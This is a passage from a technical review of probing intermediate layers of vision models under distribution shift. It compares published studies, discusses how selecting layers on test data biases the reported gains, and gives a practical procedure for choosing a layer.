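| DINOv3, 7 billion | 83.9% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| AIMv2, 2.7 billion | 82.2% | 82.7% | 83.7% |

The March result therefore seems to come largely from the model, ViT-Base, which was the only network in that study. In the later study, average accuracy rose in 11 of the 15 models. ViT-Base was the clearest exception. Accuracy also fell in three of the four DINOv3 models, but by at most one point.

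These losses make the 41.9% recovery hard to interpret. Averaged over all 15 models, the last activation raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the best pair, a recovery of about 12%. Excluding ViT-Base raises this to about 37%. The published figure probably counts a loss as zero recovery, since large losses would otherwise pull the average far down. Choosing the best residual-stream layer by test accuracy cannot produce a loss, because the last layer is one of the options.

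### Which probes learned from shifted images

In these studies, "distribution shift" usually means that the new dataset differs from the pretraining data. The probe itself is generally trained on the new dataset.

| Experiment | Probe's training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues, vision models | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Odonnat and colleagues, March | Each new dataset, including corrupted images | The same dataset |
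| Odonnat and colleagues, November, 18 datasets | Each new dataset, including corrupted images | The same dataset |
| Odonnat and colleagues, November, severity test | Clean CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |

For speckle noise, for example, the probe was trained on 8,000 noisy images and tested on 2,000 others with the same noise. This corresponds to the few-shot setting, so low accuracy at a late layer suggests a problem with that layer's features rather than a misplaced decision boundary.

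Two of the 18 datasets, the wildlife and cell images, partly break this pattern. They come from WILDS, a collection built around shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of camera, so a probe trained on one part of either dataset is still tested under a shift on the other part. On the wildlife images, the best pair's accuracy gains for the 307-million-parameter models ranged from 1.9 points for AIMv2 to 5.8 for DINOv3.

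### Harder datasets and stronger corruption

Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains on harder datasets. They defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of a probe on the last block's output across all 15 models. The rank correlation between this difficulty and the gain from the best pair was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the datasets have the same order by difficulty and by gain.

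Much of this could reflect how much room the model has to improve on each dataset. A DINOv2 model that scores 99.6% on Flowers102 can gain at most 0.4 points. On Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, the same model starts at 59.6% and gains 8.4 points. The gain removes 16% of the model's original errors on Pets, 21% on Quickdraw, 8% on infographics and 6% on the cell images. By this measure, the harder datasets do not consistently benefit more.

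The severity test gives better evidence because only the image quality changes, while the classes, network and probe stay the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained each probe once on the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images. They tested it on the 10,000 test images with five kinds of corruption, including motion blur, snow and speckle noise, each at severities 1, 3 and 5.

On average over the 15 models, the gain from the best pair rose with corruption severity, while the best depth moved earlier. The shift in depth is the stronger evidence that late layers are less robust to image corruption, because more room for improvement could explain part of the larger gain but not the shift. The shift also agrees with Uselis and Oh's zero-shot results, but comes from large pretrained models that did not learn their features from CIFAR-10.

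The test doesn't show whether the late layers do worse on corrupted images because their features are poorer or only because the probe's decision boundary is misplaced. The March results point to poorer features, at least in ViT-Base, since its late layers also did worse when the probes were trained on corrupted images. Training a second set of probes on the corrupted images, at the same layers and severities, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the boundary.

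### Models with more pretraining

The possible gain also differed between families of models. Odonnat and colleagues measured it as a relative reduction in error. For example, if accuracy rises from 66.0% to 70.3%, error falls from 34.0% to 29.7%, a relative reduction of about 13%. They compared this reduction with the number of tokens (vectors, each usually for one patch) that each family had processed in pretraining.

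| Family | Images seen in pretraining | Tokens seen | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on labels | 1.3 billion | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 billion | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 billion | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 billion | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

The image counts include repeated views of the same image. The reduction shrinks steadily as the number of tokens grows. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that a model with more pretraining is more likely to have seen images like the new ones, so a better probing point has less of a gap to close. But they warn that the pattern is observational and does not establish causation. The model families also differ in architecture, training objective, and the quality and diversity of their data.

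The order of the families also depends on the unit. AIMv2 saw three times as many images as DINOv3, but DINOv3 processed ten crops of each image, which gives it 954 tokens per image against 256 for AIMv2. If we rank the families by images instead of tokens, AIMv2 comes last in the table and the steady decline disappears. With only four families, one change of position is enough to remove the trend.

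The way the study measures gains may also partly explain why the supervised ViTs gain most. Its baseline averages the patch vectors after the last block, but these networks classify from the class token, which AIMv2 doesn't have. Repeating the comparison with the class token as the baseline wherever a model has one would show how much of the 15.7% gain remains. The smaller gains in the other families fit Harun and colleagues' finding that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1K had no tunnel.

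In the table, AIMv2 gained less than the ViTs and DINOv2, which is also evidence against autoregression as the main cause of strong intermediate layers. But the comparison is confounded because AIMv2 has a separate decoder that predicts the patches and captions, and the study probed only the image encoder. The decoder may do the specialised work that AIM's own late layers do.

Within each family, model size made no statistically significant difference to the gain. With only three or four sizes per family, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

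## How to choose the layer

Most of the gains from intermediate layers depend on knowing which layer works best on shifted images. In their zero-shot setting, Uselis and Oh train the probe without shifted images, but they use labelled shifted images to choose its layer, learning rate and penalty, which a user without such images can't do. For a ResNet with seven candidate layers and nine combinations of learning rate and penalty, they pick the best of 63 probes, compared with the best of nine for the last layer.

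### The labels behind the zero-shot results

Uselis and Oh defend their procedure as standard practice in research on distribution shift, and they acknowledge that the zero-shot gains require a held-out set for choosing the probe. One paper they cite in support, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is stricter. It treats the selection procedure as part of a method, so a method without one is incomplete, and it recommends that researchers clearly mark any result selected on the test domain and limit access to that domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) gives a reason for this caution, noting that most of the gains specialised training methods had shown on Colored MNIST vanished when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stopped using the test environment for selection.

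If there are enough labelled shifted images to train a probe, they are better used for that than for choosing the zero-shot layer. On the three datasets with groups, Uselis and Oh choose the zero-shot layer with the same held-out set that supplies their balanced few-shot training images. Refitting the last layer on those balanced images gave higher worst-group accuracy than using the set to choose the zero-shot layer, by about 6 points on Waterbirds, 7 on CelebA and 30 on MultiCelebA. The zero-shot probe is therefore practical mainly when there are enough labelled shifted images to compare a few probes but too few to train one.

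Uselis and Oh plot the effect of using fewer validation images on CIFAR-10C but do not discuss it or state any numbers. A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose two probes differ in true accuracy by *g*, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the images. With *n* validation images, the standard error of the measured difference is

√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*)

The table gives the approximate chance of choosing the better probe when *d* is 20%.

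| Validation images | True difference of 1 point | True difference of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 69% |
| 100 | 59% | 87% |
| 500 | 69% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 94% | over 99.9% |

A small number of labelled images is enough to detect a large gain from changing layers, but detecting a gain of one point takes thousands. On CelebA, layer 5 beat the last layer by about 25 points on the worst group. Even if one layer's probe were right and the other's wrong on 40% of that group's images, comparing them on 20 labelled images from the group would identify the better layer about 97% of the time.

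### How picking the best layer inflates a gain

For the ImageNet variants, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test images themselves. This adds a bias, because the layer that scores best on those images does so partly by chance.

Suppose seven intermediate layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and we test them on 500 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of seven independent scores is on average 1.35 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best-scoring layer would average 72.8%. An equally accurate last layer would average 70%, so the best intermediate layer would appear 2.8 points better only because we picked the highest of seven scores.

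In practice the errors are not independent, because every layer sees the same images. If the test set happens to contain many hard images, all the scores fall together, which doesn't help any layer win. Only the images on which the layers disagree matter. If exactly one of any two layers is right on a share *d* of the images, the expected excess is about

1.35 √(*d* / 2*n*)

For 500 images and a *d* of 10%, this gives 1.4 points, half the excess for independent errors.

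We can compare this effect with the reported gains. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes a silhouette set of 160 images and a cue-conflict set of 1,280. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports 7,500 images for ImageNet-A, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports 30,000 for ImageNet-R. The last two columns show the expected excess, in percentage points, for seven equally good layers. The final column assumes 50% accuracy, where the standard error is largest.

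| Test set | Images | Reported gain | Excess if *d* is 10% | Excess if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 160 | about 2 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Cue-conflict | 1,280 | about 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Selection alone could produce the whole gain on the silhouettes. The other gains are larger than the excess at 10% disagreement, but those on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are still small. Uselis and Oh averaged over several networks, which makes the result less variable but does not remove the bias, because the bias raises the score of each network's best layer.

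The real excess is probably smaller than in the table, because early layers are too inaccurate on ImageNet to be among the best. With three equally good layers instead of seven, the factor of 1.35 falls to 0.85. On the other hand, each cue-conflict image combines one of 160 object photographs with one of 48 textures, so the 1,280 images provide less independent information than 1,280 unrelated ones would.

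Another problem with ImageNet-A is that Hendrycks and colleagues built it by discarding every candidate image that their ResNet-50s classified correctly. A probe on an earlier layer of a similar network could score higher on the remaining images simply because it makes different mistakes.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes a partial remedy, which is to make one choice for several test domains at once. Doing so reduced the possible leak, measured as the difference in test accuracy between selecting on the test domain and selecting on unshifted data. For the ImageNet variants, the remedy would mean choosing a single layer per network for all four sets.

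None of this inflates the large zero-shot leads on Waterbirds and CelebA, because Uselis and Oh chose those layers on separate validation images.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs no shifted images. For ResNets, the obvious choice is layer 7, the features just before the final averaging, because it beat layer 8 in all of Uselis and Oh's comparisons. It captures nearly all of the possible zero-shot gain on Waterbirds and all of the possible few-shot gain on CIFAR-100C, but less than a tenth of the possible few-shot gain on CIFAR-10C. The rule is a cautious choice that rarely seems to reduce accuracy. However, the evidence comes from one study, and the rule is based on test results from these same datasets. It also doesn't apply to a vision transformer that classifies from its class token, because such a network has no final averaging step to skip.

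For transformers, Odonnat and colleagues propose probing the feedforward activation in the last block, which improved accuracy in 63.7% of their 270 pairs of models and datasets. The gain depends on the kind of new data. For the four models with 307 million parameters, it averaged 1.8 points across the wildlife and cell images and five datasets of drawings, paintings and other styles. On the three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, it averaged only 0.2 points, compared with about 1.6 for the best combination of layer and module. The small gain fits their finding that the best depth moves earlier as corruption gets stronger, since the rule always probes the last block.

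Odonnat and colleagues also picked this rule after seeing which module performed best most often on the same 270 pairs, so its success rate on new models may be lower. In their earlier study, they recommended the activation for strong shifts and the normalised output of the attention step for weak ones. Following that advice requires some idea of how strong the shift is.

The same layers are unlikely to suit every task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* describes a method that scores layers on 20% of the new task's training data. In one version of CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, the method selected layers 4 to 6 for telling car models apart and layers 8 to 10 for bird species.

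### Signals that need few or no shifted labels

Rank, collapse and sensitivity, which researchers use to explain why late layers fail, could also serve to choose a layer.

| Signal | Data needed | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rank | Unlabelled images | Rank and accuracy on other datasets peaked at the same layer of a ResNet-34 | In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's shortfall nearly doubled while the rank of the class scores stayed at 9 |
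| Strong collapse on the new labels | Labelled images from the new data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose almost linearly with collapse in ImageNet networks | On CIFAR-10C, layer 8 was the most collapsed but layer 6 the most accurate |
| Low sensitivity | Unlabelled shifted images, plus group labels for rare groups | Less sensitive layers tended to be more accurate on corrupted CIFAR images | A layer can be insensitive and still useless |

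Anyone who can measure collapse on the new labels can instead train a probe on them and measure its accuracy directly. Measuring collapse on the original training images requires no new labels, but it doesn't show which layer to use, because the most collapsed layer is usually the last one and the least collapsed may be an early layer that barely separates the classes.

Low sensitivity is the most attractive signal in practice, because unlabelled images from a new camera or hospital are often easy to get. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compared the class tokens of 10,000 ordinary ImageNet images with those of 10,000 shifted ones at every block of a ViT-Base. The shifted sets included corrupted photographs and ImageNet-R. But unlike Uselis and Oh, the paper found that the two groups were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers,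 so a user looking for low sensitivity would avoid those layers.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Uselis and Oh measured individual features in a ResNet-18, while the later study measured how well whole feature vectors form separate clusters. A middle layer might also encode image noise along directions that the classifier ignores, so a user can't tell from sensitivity alone whether a probe will fail. No selection rule based on rank, collapse or sensitivity has yet shown gains comparable to those from labelled validation images.

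### Separability on unseen classes

Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification*, proposed a measure of how well a layer separates classes that the network has never seen. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks to recognise 15 Chinese calligraphers from their brushwork and kept five other calligraphers aside. At each layer, they sorted images by the unseen five into clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then compared the clusters with the true labels using normalised mutual information (NMI):

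NMI = 2*I*(*A*;*B*) / (*H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*))

*A* is the cluster assignment, *B* is the true class, *I* is their mutual information and *H* is the entropy. A score of 1 means the clusters match the classes perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With two equally large classes, two clusters that each contain 90% of one class and 10% of the other score about 0.53.

The best layer varied between networks, with no predictable trend across depth. A follow-up paper, *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024), compared six networks on the calligraphy dataset and on CIFAR-100, where the unseen classes were five kinds of flower. A ViT separated the unseen classes best in its first third, while a Swin transformer did so only at its final stage. For most networks, the best layer was the same on both datasets. It was usually also the best layer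 when measured with a linear probe or a nearest-neighbour score.

Scoring the clusters requires labels, even though forming them doesn't. Gerritz and colleagues used 500 labelled images from each of the five unseen classes, which would be enough to train a linear probe instead. Clusters can also miss usable information. On the CIFAR-100 flowers, the Swin transformer's best NMI was only 0.04, but a linear probe classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

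The agreement between datasets is more useful, since it suggests that a user could find the best layer on one dataset and use it on another. For corrupted images, however, Uselis and Oh found that the best layer for a given corruption often differed between CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C. This may be because Dyballa and colleagues started both versions of each network from the same ImageNet weights, whereas Uselis and Oh's two ResNet-18s learned from different datasets. Using one dataset to choose the layer for another may therefore be safer when both networks share their pretraining.

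### Combining layers instead of choosing one

A classifier trained on several layers at once can learn which to use. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind for image networks. It pools the features of every layer, rescales them and trains one linear classifier on all of them, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. It then keeps the features with the largest weights and trains a new classifier on those. On 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, it raised average accuracy over a last-layer classifier from 57.0% to 65.8% for a ResNet-50 and from 52.8% to 63.3% for a ViT-Base. Choosing individual features worked better than choosing whole layers, and features chosen for one task usually did worse on another.

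Attentive layer fusion (ALF), which Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, developed for vision transformers, weights the layers separately for each image. From every block it takes the class token and the average of the patch vectors, so a network with 12 blocks supplies 24 vectors. One learned linear map turns each vector into a key **k**<sub>i</sub>, and another turns it into a value **v**<sub>i</sub>. A learned query **q**, the same for all images, determines the weight of each vector:

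*a*<sub>i</sub> = exp(**q**·**k**<sub>i</sub> / √*d*<sub>h</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(**q**·**k**<sub>j</sub> / √*d*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>h</sub> is the length of a key. The output is the weighted sum Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>**v**<sub>i</sub>. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own maps, and their combined output goes to a linear classifier. Because the keys depend on the image, the module can give more weight to an early layer for one image and to a late layer for another. The transformer's weights stay frozen.

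Ciernik and colleagues compared ALF with a linear probe on the last class token, using 20 datasets and nine transformers. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The table shows each method's average result over all datasets and models, and the number of datasets on which it did worse than the linear probe.

| What the classifier reads | Type of classifier | Average gain | Datasets with a loss |
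|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, class token and patch average | Linear | 1.3 points | 3 |
| Last layer, class token and patch average | Attention | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Last layer, every token | Attention | 5.3 points | 3 |
| All layers, class token and patch average | Linear | 3.8 points | 4 |
| All layers, class token and patch average (ALF) | Attention | 5.5 points | 0 |

With the same two kinds of vector and the same attention, adding the earlier layers raised the gain from 1.8 to 5.5 points, which is good evidence that these layers hold useful information. But attention over all patches of the last layer gained almost as much, so a transformer's last layer also contains much that the class token leaves out. The two approaches differ more in reliability than in average accuracy, since attention over all patches helped greatly on some datasets and hurt slightly on others.

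The gains range from 27.3 points on house numbers and 13.5 on traffic signs to less than one on CIFAR-10 and photographs of pets. Without the house numbers, the average gain falls to 4.4 points. On tissue images, a linear classifier on all layers gained 5.3 points and ALF only 2.9. Ciernik and colleagues attribute ALF's smaller gain to overfitting, although they already use several forms of regularisation to limit it, including random changes to the features during training. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, the version for the ICML 2026 conference, reports that ALF trains 36 times faster than fine-tuning and adds less than 5% to the transformer's parameter count.

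ALF learns its weights from labelled images of the new task, so it solves the problem of choosing a layer only in the few-shot setting. If it learned from unshifted images alone, training would favour the layers that best predict the labels of those images, including any that make a spurious cue easy to read. Detecting this would still require labelled shifted images.

### A procedure for choosing

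If you have thousands of labelled shifted images, you can split them into three parts. Use of the first part is to train a probe at every layer, including the last. The second is for choosing among the probes, and the third is for measuring the chosen probe once. The last-layer probe should be tuned as carefully as the others, since a poor fit can lower its accuracy by several points. For a vision transformer, the candidates should also include the feedforward activations, and ALF is worth trying too. If some groups are rare, you should balance the training part across groups and choose the probe by worst-group accuracy.

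With a few dozen to a few hundred, limit the comparison to a few candidates. For a ResNet, these could be the last layer, the features before averaging, and the ends of the second and third stages. Use cross-validation, which lets each image serve for both training and validation in turn, and compare probes trained on the shifted images with probes trained on the original ones. Then count the images that only the earlier layer gets right, *b*, and those that only the last layer gets right, *c*. A reasonable rule is to prefer the earlier layer if

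*b* − *c* > 2√(*b* + *c*)

For example, 14 against 5 just passes, because the difference is 9 and the threshold is 8.7. With more than two candidates, the threshold should be higher, since it is more likely that at least one will pass by luck.

Without labelled images from the shifted data, a user can choose the layer with a substitute. If the expected shift is blur or noise, the user can add it to labelled images that the network has not trained on. If it is a new hospital or camera, the user can reserve one of the existing sources for selection, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* does with a separate validation environment. If it is a larger share of rare groups, the original data may already contain examples that the user can set aside before training the network. The layer chosen with a substitute may still be wrong for the real shift.

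If no substitute exists, the features before averaging are a sensible default for a ResNet, provided there is enough memory. For a vision transformer, the last layer is the safer default. The last block's activation is worth considering for larger models, but not for ViT-Base. Accuracy on ordinary validation images isn't a reliable basis for choosing, because it tends to be higher for late layers.
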